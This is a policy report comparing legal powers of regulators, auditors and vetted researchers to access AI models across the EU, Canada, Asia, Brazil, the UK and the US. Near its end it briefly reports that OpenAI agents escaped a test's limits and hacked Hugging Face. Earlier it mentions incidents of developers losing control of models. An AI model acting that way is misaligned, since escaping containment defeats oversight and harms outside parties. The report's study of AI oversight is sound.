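It is less clear whether researchers can study the rest of ChatGPT. Vetted researchers can request data only to study the risks covered by Article 34 or a company's measures against those risks. Article 34 requires the company to assess the risks of its service "and its related systems".

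On the narrow reading, the designated service is ChatGPT's search function, and a chat that never searches the web falls outside it. In support, Vermeulen and Lemoine point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. The figure of 159.1 million also counts only people who use search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say one could also argue for a broad reading, on which the chat function is itself a related system, because users reach both functions through the same interface and can move between them in a single conversation.

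A researcher studying whether long conversations with ChatGPT worsen teenagers' mental health could request data about those conversations under the broad reading, but under the narrow reading only if they involved search. A study of how ChatGPT chooses sources for election news would qualify under either reading. The broad reading fits the way people use the product, but OpenAI has a good argument for the narrow one, because ChatGPT qualified for designation only as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of these questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises OpenAI.

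The case for covering the model is stronger than the case for covering the chat function, because the model also writes the search answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even on the narrow reading, Article 34 extends to how OpenAI designed the model, including its training data and how it ranks sources. But even if OpenAI has to assess a risk, it may not have to give researchers the material behind its assessment. Researchers are entitled only to "data", which neither the Act nor the delegated act defines. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies take advantage of this by interpreting "data" as predefined, anonymised statistics.

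The delegated act does not list training data among its examples of data researchers can request, but it says that the kinds of data they can request may change. A vetted researcher might ask which news outlets appear in ChatGPT's training data and how often. OpenAI would probably object that the answer is a trade secret, and the regulator could then let the researcher search the data in a secure environment without taking a copy.

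A request for white-box access would be much less likely to succeed. Model weights are data too, but a researcher would learn little from them without running the model, and Article 40(4) does not mention testing or modifying a system. Regulators, but not researchers, can require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them under Article 40(3), which appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. OpenAI's auditor might get closer to the model, but OpenAI will choose that auditor. Vetted researchers are therefore more likely to receive records of what ChatGPT has done than a chance to evaluate the model themselves, and the EU's AI Act gives them no equivalent right.

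## Access powers in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It gives public authorities extensive access to AI products and models, in some cases as much as the developer's own employees have. Others can get access only if an authority appoints them, they have a contract with the developer, or the developer gives permission.

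The Act has separate rules for systems and models. A high-risk AI system is a product for a sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of the "systemic risk" these models may pose.

| Who gets access | To what | Main limit |
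|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies (Article 43) | Documentation and data sets; the trained model as a last resort | Mainly biometrics and some regulated products |
| National market surveillance authorities (Article 74) | Documentation and data sets; source code on two conditions | High-risk systems only |
| Public bodies protecting fundamental rights (Article 77) | Documentation, and testing on request | Must go through the market surveillance authority |
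| The Commission and its appointed experts (Article 92) | General-purpose models, including weights | Needs a compliance or systemic-risk reason |
| Evaluators under the Code of Practice | Models before and after release, including versions with fewer safeguards | Voluntary for the developer, which picks the evaluators |

### Most high-risk systems need no outside assessor

Before a company sells a high-risk system, it must check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The Act calls this check a conformity assessment and the company a provider. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, providers in seven of these areas do the assessment themselves.

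Employment is one of the seven. A company selling software that ranks job applicants must have an outside bias audit before a New York employer can use the software, but it will not need an outside assessor to sell it in the EU. The company will do the EU assessment itself, though it will have to check much more than New York's law requires.

The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. A biometrics provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards can choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. The provider must use a notified body if the standards do not exist or it has applied only part of them. The standards are late, and publishing them will probably reduce outside assessment, because providers that follow them can then assess themselves.

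The provider can pick any notified body, so the arrangement is like hiring an auditor, except that a state has vetted the firm. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, is assessed under those laws, with the AI requirements added. If the product law requires a notified body, that body checks the AI too. Amendments in 2026 confirmed that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

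When a notified body is involved, it has strong access rights. Annex VII of the Act gives it the technical documentation and, where relevant, full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it can run its own. Once it has exhausted other reasonable means, it can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. This gives a private assessor a legal right to white-box access, but few systems will ever be subject to it. The notified body's work also ends in a certificate, not a public report of its findings.

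### Why lawmakers chose self-assessment

The Commission modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers of many ordinary goods check their own products, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. Regulators then look for unsafe products on the market. In the memorandum explaining its 2021 proposal, the Commission argued that internal checks before sale and strong enforcement afterwards would be a reasonable start for AI.

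The Commission also thought too few people were able to audit AI. Its memorandum described expertise in auditing AI as "only now being accumulated". Existing certifiers knew about product safety risks, such as a lift falling, but a program that rejects loan applicants poses a different kind of risk. The preamble to the final Act keeps this reasoning and limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

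In a joint opinion in June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities asked for outside assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk AI. Lawmakers did not adopt this rule, but Article 43 lets the Commission later extend notified-body assessment to the seven high-risk areas other than biometrics. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

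The capacity condition could be hard to meet. As long as few systems need a notified body, firms have little reason to hire and train people to assess AI, so the shortage that justified self-assessment may continue. A fixed date for wider outside assessment would have given them a reason to prepare. The Commission could reasonably reply that requiring outside assessment without the assessors to do it would either stop companies from selling their products or lead to careless certification.

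### Companies can still decide that the rules do not apply

New York's hiring law failed partly because employers could privately decide that it did not cover their software. The AI Act has a similar weakness. A provider whose system is used in one of the eight areas can still conclude that it is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task.

Unlike a New York employer, a provider that claims an exemption has to declare it in a public EU database. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, would have deleted this duty. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, reports that the final deal kept the duty but no longer requires providers to publish a summary of their reasons. Researchers will therefore be able to see that a provider has claimed an exemption and on which legal ground,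 but not how the provider justified it. Regulators can ask for the full assessment.

This is still an improvement on New York's law. Wright and colleagues could not tell an employer that had no covered software from one that was hiding an audit. A list of claimed exemptions would have partly solved that problem, though it would not include a company that ignored the law altogether.

### What national regulators can demand

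Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products already on sale. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 74* entitles them to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where they need it for their work. They can get this access remotely, including through a programming interface.

Source code is harder to get. The authority can obtain it only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. This order protects trade secrets, but a regulator that suspects a provider of deliberate concealment has to start with that provider's own data and documents.

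Article 74 does not mention model weights. The code of a machine-learning system may show how the developer trained and runs it, but individual decisions depend mostly on the weights. A regulator that wanted to inspect the weights would have to argue that they count as source code, or rely on its general powers under EU product law. The rules for general-purpose models avoid this problem by listing weights separately.

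### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 gives access to public bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination. A national equality body, for instance, could use it to investigate hiring software that seems to reject older applicants. The Omnibus changed how this works, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* sets the old and new wording side by side. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.)

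The original text let these bodies request documentation themselves and required them only to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they must ask that authority, which gets the material from the company if it does not already have it. The new text sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay", so the equality body has to wait if the authority is slow or short of staff.

The amendment also widened the right to cover any information or documentation under the Act, whereas the original covered only documentation on high-risk systems in the eight listed areas. Bodies that can question companies directly under other laws keep those powers, but the new route under the Act depends on another regulator's cooperation.

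While the Omnibus was still a proposal, Ireland's human rights commission, IHREC, asked for changes to ensure that bodies like itself could promptly obtain, understand and use the documents. It also objected that the amendments were going ahead without an adequate impact assessment.

If the documents do not show whether a company has broken fundamental rights law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests, and the authority must closely involve the body in them. In the hiring example, the testers could submit paired applications, which New York's auditors have no right to do. A rejected applicant or a campaign group has no right to do this under the AI Act either, although anyone can complain to the authorities, which may then investigate.

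### The Omnibus postpones the duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amends the Act and delays most duties for high-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start date moves from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national regulators and assessment arrangements. In 2021 the Commission gave the shortage of assessors as a reason for limiting outside assessment, and the shortage thus helped to delay the remaining duties five years later.

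Until the new dates, the authorities' right to see documentation is of little use for high-risk systems, because companies do not yet have to produce the documentation. A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date can also keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, but if its users are public authorities, it must comply by August 2, 2030.

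### Inspections by the AI Office

The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office much stronger. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT appears to qualify on both grounds.

During an inspection, officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. They can call on national police if the company obstructs them, and need a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. The AI Office can also order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. A company that refuses an inspection or ignores a binding information request risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it complies.

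The AI Office may appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help. Private auditors can therefore gain access without the developer's agreement, but only if the AI Office chooses to appoint them. In the smaller group of cases where one of these systems needs a notified body's assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and delegates it to that body. The provider still pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission.

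The new powers are awkward to combine with those under the Digital Services Act. For AI inside very large platforms and search engines, regulators are supposed to start with the risk assessments and audits under that Act. But according to the preamble to the Omnibus, regulators can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's auditor found something alarming in ChatGPT, the AI Office might have to ask for the same evidence again.

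### What leads to an evaluation of a general-purpose model

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus did not delay them. It will usually start by requesting documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's current text, lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.

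*Article 92*, from the same European Commission collection, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information the office had obtained under Article 91 was not enough. The office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks across the EU. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.

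A risk investigation can follow a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The European Commission has appointed 60 members, most of them academics. The panel includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Article 90*, published by the European Commission, lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of members must support it, so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes.

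The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to send the request. Panel members therefore have more influence than ordinary researchers but no right to inspect a model themselves. The panel's rules also call for "due regard" to trade secrets (Springlex, *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*, 2025). In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers or users had lost control of models, and on whether people can still monitor what models do.

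### As much access as an employee

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

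The regulation says that access may include:

- programming interfaces and internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- inspecting and changing the system's state while someone is interacting with it

The draft had already named internal access, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The final text adds that the Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and for more. In principle, this covers the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues consider necessary for a rigorous audit.

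The Commission may request only the access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. Its decision must specify the means, conditions and deadline. It can also set a minimum connection speed. An evaluator who needs a million answers could run out of time on a slow connection. The developer may not impose technical or other limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions in its logs might train the model to pass them, or work out what the regulator suspected. But without logs, the developer is less likely to notice if an evaluator misuses the access or an intruder steals it. The regulation therefore lets the Commission restrict logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and requires the Commission to check an expert's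 information security before appointing them.

### How the Commission appoints experts

The Commission normally advertises for experts and can keep a standing list of those who qualify. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire evaluators under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the candidate has had a contract with the developer or any of its competitors in at least the previous 12 months.

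Such contracts do not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban might leave the Commission with few candidates, because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained much of it by working with the companies that build them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own small staff. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

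The developer can object to an expert on grounds such as a lack of independence, but it has no veto. The experts must keep business secrets confidential. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the experts' findings, so the public might not learn of a serious problem unless it led to a published decision.

Suppose 31 panel members vote to warn the AI Office that a new model can break into power companies' networks. The AI Office informs the AI Board and asks the developer for its test records. If the records don't settle the question, the Commission can order access to the weights and to a version of the model without safeguards, and appoint two panel members to run the tests. Any outsider who gets access to the model during this process acts on the Commission's behalf. If the risk is real, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it,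 restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. In an emergency, it can block the model before opening formal proceedings.

A developer that refuses access could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, under Article 101, which is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than 9 billion euros. The same maximum applies to other breaches. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing access, 1% of turnover or 7.5 million euros, but this appears to be a mistake.

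### Outside testing moves into a voluntary code

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but not to let outsiders carry out the evaluations. The European Parliament's June 2023 negotiating position called for developers of foundation models (roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models) to involve independent experts in evaluating them. The final Act's preamble instead mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice to the developer.

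Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the final Act included a right of access for researchers like the one for vetted researchers in the Digital Services Act.

Outside testing returned in the Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Decoder reported that the first draft, in November 2024, called for bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties to carry out "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment".

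At least one industry submission during the drafting of the Code proposed making outside assessment voluntary, correctly noting that the Act allows either internal or external testing. But the Code was supposed to describe good practice in more detail than the Act does, and a company checking its own model has an incentive to stop looking once the results are good enough.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, kept the requirement. Developers would obtain independent assessments of systemic risk before releasing a model, unless it was sufficiently safe, and help outsiders explore it afterwards. Some tech industry bodies complained in response that external risk assessments were "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May. The final version, in July 2025, kept the requirement but narrowed it to independent model evaluations.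 An assessment of systemic risk might also cover how likely an attack is or whether the company's safeguards are good enough, while a model evaluation can be limited to what the model does in tests.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience evaluating models and good information security. They should get enough time and "adequate" access, which can include a model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes in its comparison of companies' testing.

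One of two exceptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, judged partly by whether it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This spares companies from repeating expensive tests on minor updates. But benchmarks can miss a new ability, and the company makes the comparison itself.

A company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it has looked for qualified ones early enough and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. With so few qualified evaluators, searches could fail often, especially if several developers release models in the same month. A company could also make failure more likely by offering poor terms.

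After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written-out reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Companies publish the criteria for choosing evaluators and can set stricter ones for the more sensitive versions. An academic who met the criteria would have a good argument for access, but the company would still decide whether to grant it.

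The Code also contains a safe harbour, in which signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

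This promise goes well beyond what most outside testers have had, but it covers evaluators a company has admitted, and uninvited researchers cannot count on it.

### What signing the Code means

In August 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a list of signatories that included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

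Signing the Code does not make it law, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that follows the Code can rely on it to show how it meets its duties under the Act, but does not get a legal presumption that it complies. Meta has the same duties but must show compliance another way. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust and other companies can expect more requests for information.

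The Code therefore gives the Commission some leverage over companies that sign it. If a signatory turned away every evaluator, the AI Office could ask how it was meeting its duty to evaluate the model properly, and could ultimately use Article 92 to send in its own experts. The rejected evaluators could complain, but the Code gives them no procedure like the one for vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act.

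## Audit provisions in other countries, 2022 to 2026

Canada has drafted two bills that would let outsiders examine AI products, but by December 2026 it had enacted neither. The first relied on auditors and died in January 2025. The second would let accredited research bodies see data held by chatbot companies, and Parliament is still considering it. China and South Korea have AI rules in force, but they mainly give officials access.

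### Canada's audit order

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. A member of Parliament noted in a committee hearing recorded on openparliament.ca that the original text did not require an assessment before an AI system went on sale, but that section 15 let a minister order an audit.

According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the minister could have ordered a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken one of its duties under the Act, such as reducing the risks of a "high-impact" system, or had ignored an order to hand over records. The company would have had to pay for either kind of audit and give the minister the report. Regulations would have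 set the auditor's qualifications.

A company that obstructed or misled an independent auditor would have committed an offence, with a fine of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. But an audit could begin only once the minister suspected a problem, and the company's records might have given little cause for suspicion because they only had to describe its safety measures "in general terms". A vendor whose hiring tool rejected older applicants could have kept adequate records, so the minister would often have depended on complaints or the company's own reports of harm.

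### An outside check before release

In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that went much further. Before a company first released a general-purpose AI system, a qualified third party would have had to assess whether the company had met the Act's requirements. These included assessing foreseeable harms, adding safeguards against them, testing those safeguards and building in features that allow human oversight.

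The clause would have required a compliance audit for systems such as ChatGPT, more than two years before Illinois enacted such a requirement. The assessor would have had to check that the company had tested its safeguards, but not to repeat the tests, and the clause left the details to regulations. The minister's guide to the amendments does not mention the outside assessment in its section on general-purpose systems.

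A company would also have needed a new assessment whenever a change to a system could create different risks or weaken the safeguards. Letting a chatbot send emails would probably have counted. This could have become expensive for companies that update their products every few weeks. The clause had no exception like the one in the EU's code of practice for models that are "similarly safe or safer". The amendments did not require an outside assessment for high-impact systems, which included hiring software and face recognition.

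The amendments also moved the audit power from the minister to an AI and Data Commissioner, after critics had seen a conflict between enforcing the Act and the ministry's job of promoting economic development. The Commissioner could act when a company was likely to break the law, and could carry out the audit directly by entering business premises, copying data, and testing systems and models. Companies could not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, because the power to demand information explicitly covered confidential business information.

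A private auditor's rights were vaguer. The company had to give "all assistance that is reasonably required", but the specific powers to enter and test belonged to the Commissioner, who could delegate them only to staff in the minister's department. The Commissioner could have used an outside laboratory to run the tests. Neither the audit clause nor the assessment before release gave access to researchers or civil society groups acting on their own initiative.

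Parliament never voted on these clauses. Bill C-27 lapsed on January 6, 2025, with Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's resignation and the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session and cancels its unfinished bills (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What's Next After AIDA?*). The committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause (Gowling WLG, 2025). The immediate cause of the lapse was unrelated to auditing, although the bill had already spent two and a half years in Parliament.

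### Canada's bill on chatbots

The Canadian government has not revived AIDA. In June 2026 it introduced *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), which would regulate AI chatbots along with social networks. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and a new Digital Safety Commission would audit their compliance.

The bill would also open some of the companies' data to researchers. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the process would work as follows:

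1. Each company sends the Commission a safety plan, with an inventory of the data it used to prepare most of the plan.
2. The Commission accredits organisations whose main purpose is research or education. Individuals cannot apply.
3. An accredited organisation reads the inventories, which companies need not publish, and requests specific data for a research project.
4. The Commission can order the company to provide the data, with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
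5. If the company does not comply, the organisation can complain to the Commission.

This resembles the EU's procedure for vetted researchers, but Canadian researchers could see less because they could request only data listed in the inventory. For chatbots, the inventory excludes conversations with users. A researcher could therefore request the figures behind a company's claim that its chatbot handles suicidal users well, but could not read the conversations to check the claim.

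The inventory lists only data that the company used, so it also depends on how thoroughly the company has assessed its own risks. The plan must summarise the company's internal research on harms, but the inventory can omit the data behind that summary unless the company also used the data elsewhere in the plan. The bill says only that the Commission "may" accredit an organisation and "may" order access, so even a well-qualified university would have no guaranteed right of access.

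Companies would have fewer grounds to object than in the EU. The Commission could amend or cancel an order if the company could not comply or would suffer undue hardship. Trade secrecy is not a separate ground, though it could affect the conditions of access. A company that defied an order would risk a penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

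The Commission's own inspectors could enter premises with a warrant or the occupant's consent, search computer systems and copy documents. They could bring anyone they thought necessary, so an outside expert could take part. Unlike AIDA's amendments, the inspection clauses do not mention testing a model.

On December 5, 2026, the bill was in the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The bill may pass with its research clauses largely intact, because the government has a majority and the arguments described in MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) are mostly about a minimum age for social media and the definition of hate speech. But regulations still have to settle many details, including accreditation criteria, and DLA Piper expects it could take years for every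 provision to take effect.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It has special rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, loans, health care and energy supply, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations must report their safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

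Article 40 lets the ministry investigate AI companies, including by entering their offices and examining ledgers and documents. The newspaper Asia Economy reported that the ministry added this article on the day a parliamentary subcommittee considered the bill, and that lawmakers passed it without much discussion. The ministry told them it needed the power to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes.

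In South Korea, a complaint or report is enough to start an investigation. Companies worried that competitors would file false ones, according to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, and start-ups feared that a single investigation could cripple them. Canada's AIDA set a higher bar by requiring the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the law. South Korea's lower bar lets officials look into a problem before they have much evidence, which is useful when most of the evidence is inside the company.

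The government has been slow to use its new powers. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose administrative fines. That period cannot end before January 2027.

The Act encourages outside checks. Under Article 30, the government must support companies that voluntarily seek verification or certification, and public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must consider certified products first. A company that sells to hospitals or government agencies therefore has a commercial reason to invite an outside assessor, but it can still decline. None of the article headings in the version published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) mentions compulsory outside audits or access for researchers, although the articles themselves could contain a narrower provision.

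### China

China regulates AI mainly through rules for particular technologies. Chinese scholars proposed a general AI law in 2024, but their draft has no legal force. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) is a translation of the draft.

Since 2022, China has required companies to give its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended this duty to public chatbots that could have similar influence and also required a security assessment. When regulators inspect a service, the company must explain its algorithm and the source, size, type and labelling of its training data, and provide technical help.

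For the security assessment, a 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions on subjects that include political content, discrimination and privacy. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside institution. The state sets the criteria in both cases, so a chatbot may do well as much because it avoids forbidden political topics as because it is safe. Participating institutions must keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential. An outside assessor in China therefore works for the company or the regulator and has limited freedom to tell the public what it finds.

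### Japan and Brazil

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, is mainly meant to promote the technology. The government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can advise the companies involved. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty if they don't, so in practice the government relies on their goodwill, much as an evaluator without access rights relies on a developer's.

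Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would require impact assessments for high-risk AI. As introduced, it let the regulator decide when someone outside the company must conduct or audit the assessment. This would let Brazil start with a few sensitive uses and add others as more auditors became available, but a cautious regulator might never require an outsider. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

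Brazil's data protection law already contains a narrower audit power. If a company cites trade secrets as its reason for not explaining an automated decision, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. In other countries, companies use secrecy to resist audits.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. The country's legal powers of access come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require a report on a social network or search service from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves. The company must pay and help the expert.

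The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a minister make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. The Act gives researchers no access until a minister makes these regulations, which would also specify who qualifies, what they can see and how much companies can withhold. The regulations could cover AI only where it forms part of a service under the Online Safety Act, so they could not cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

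### Who gets access under these laws

| Country and provision | Kind of access | Who gets it | To what | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIDA as introduced | Audit by order | The company or an auditor it hires | A suspected breach of the Act | Died in January 2025 |
| Canada, AIDA amendments | Mandatory outside audit | A qualified third party | Compliance before a general-purpose system's release | Died in January 2025 |
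| Canada, Bill C-34 | Researcher access | Accredited research and education bodies | Data in the company's inventory, without chats | In committee |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | State inspection | The Commission's inspectors | Premises, computer systems and documents | In committee |
| South Korea, Article 40 | State inspection | Ministry officials | Offices, ledgers and documents | In force |
| South Korea, Article 30 | Voluntary certification | Certifiers the company invites | Whatever the certification requires | In force |
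| China, generative AI rules | State inspection | Regulators | Explanations of the algorithm and training data | In force |
| China, security assessment | Required test, outside assessor optional | The company or an institution it hires | The model's answers | In force |
| Japan, AI law | Government study | The government | What companies provide | In force, without penalties |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 as introduced | Outside audit if the regulator requires it | An external professional | The impact assessment | Senate passed an amended version |
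| UK, Online Safety Act | Outside report by order | An expert Ofcom appoints or approves | Online services | In force |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | Researcher access | Researchers who meet future rules | Information on online safety | Needs regulations |

State inspection is the easiest of these powers to put into force because a government can give it to officials it already employs. The Canadian and Brazilian proposals for outside audits of AI systems both needed further regulations to define which auditors were qualified or when a company had to use one. Both researcher-access provisions, like the EU's, come from online safety law. They would help researchers study how a product affects its users, but would do little to help them test a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

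## Voluntary access and the legal risk to uninvited researchers, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders still need the developer's permission to test unreleased AI models, but the agreements have become more formal since 2023, and some evaluators now have extensive access. Uninvited researchers have access only to the public product. Some of their methods break the developer's terms of service, and a few might break US computer-crime or copyright law.

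### Pledges, agreements and an executive order

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that independent experts would do part of the safety testing of their models before release. The companies chose the experts and faced no specific penalty for breaking the promise. That October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their own test results to the government. His order gave outsiders no access, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

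At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do this testing. In April 2024, Politico reported that several major developers had still not given the institute early access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In an answer of December 3, 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said the British institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment.

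The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm DWT (2026). techyes' *Trump ai executive order* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early reviews in May 2026.

Outsiders can do little when a company falls short of a pledge. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking one by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month before publishing a detailed report on its safety tests. They used an open letter because the pledge gave them no way to enforce it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chair of the Commons science committee then wrote to the government, in a letter published as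 the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 kept American testing voluntary. It directs officials to design a framework through which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models", according to MoFo's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that federal cybersecurity agencies will do the reviews. Trump had pulled an earlier voluntary version, under which companies would have shared models 14 to 90 days before release, because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness. The final order requests access up to 30 days before release, according to techyes.

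Some private companies may get early access too. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) expects the government to choose "trusted partners", which may have to disclose sensitive information and keep working with officials in return. Those terms are unlikely to appeal to researchers who want to publish criticism of a model, even if the government were willing to choose such researchers.

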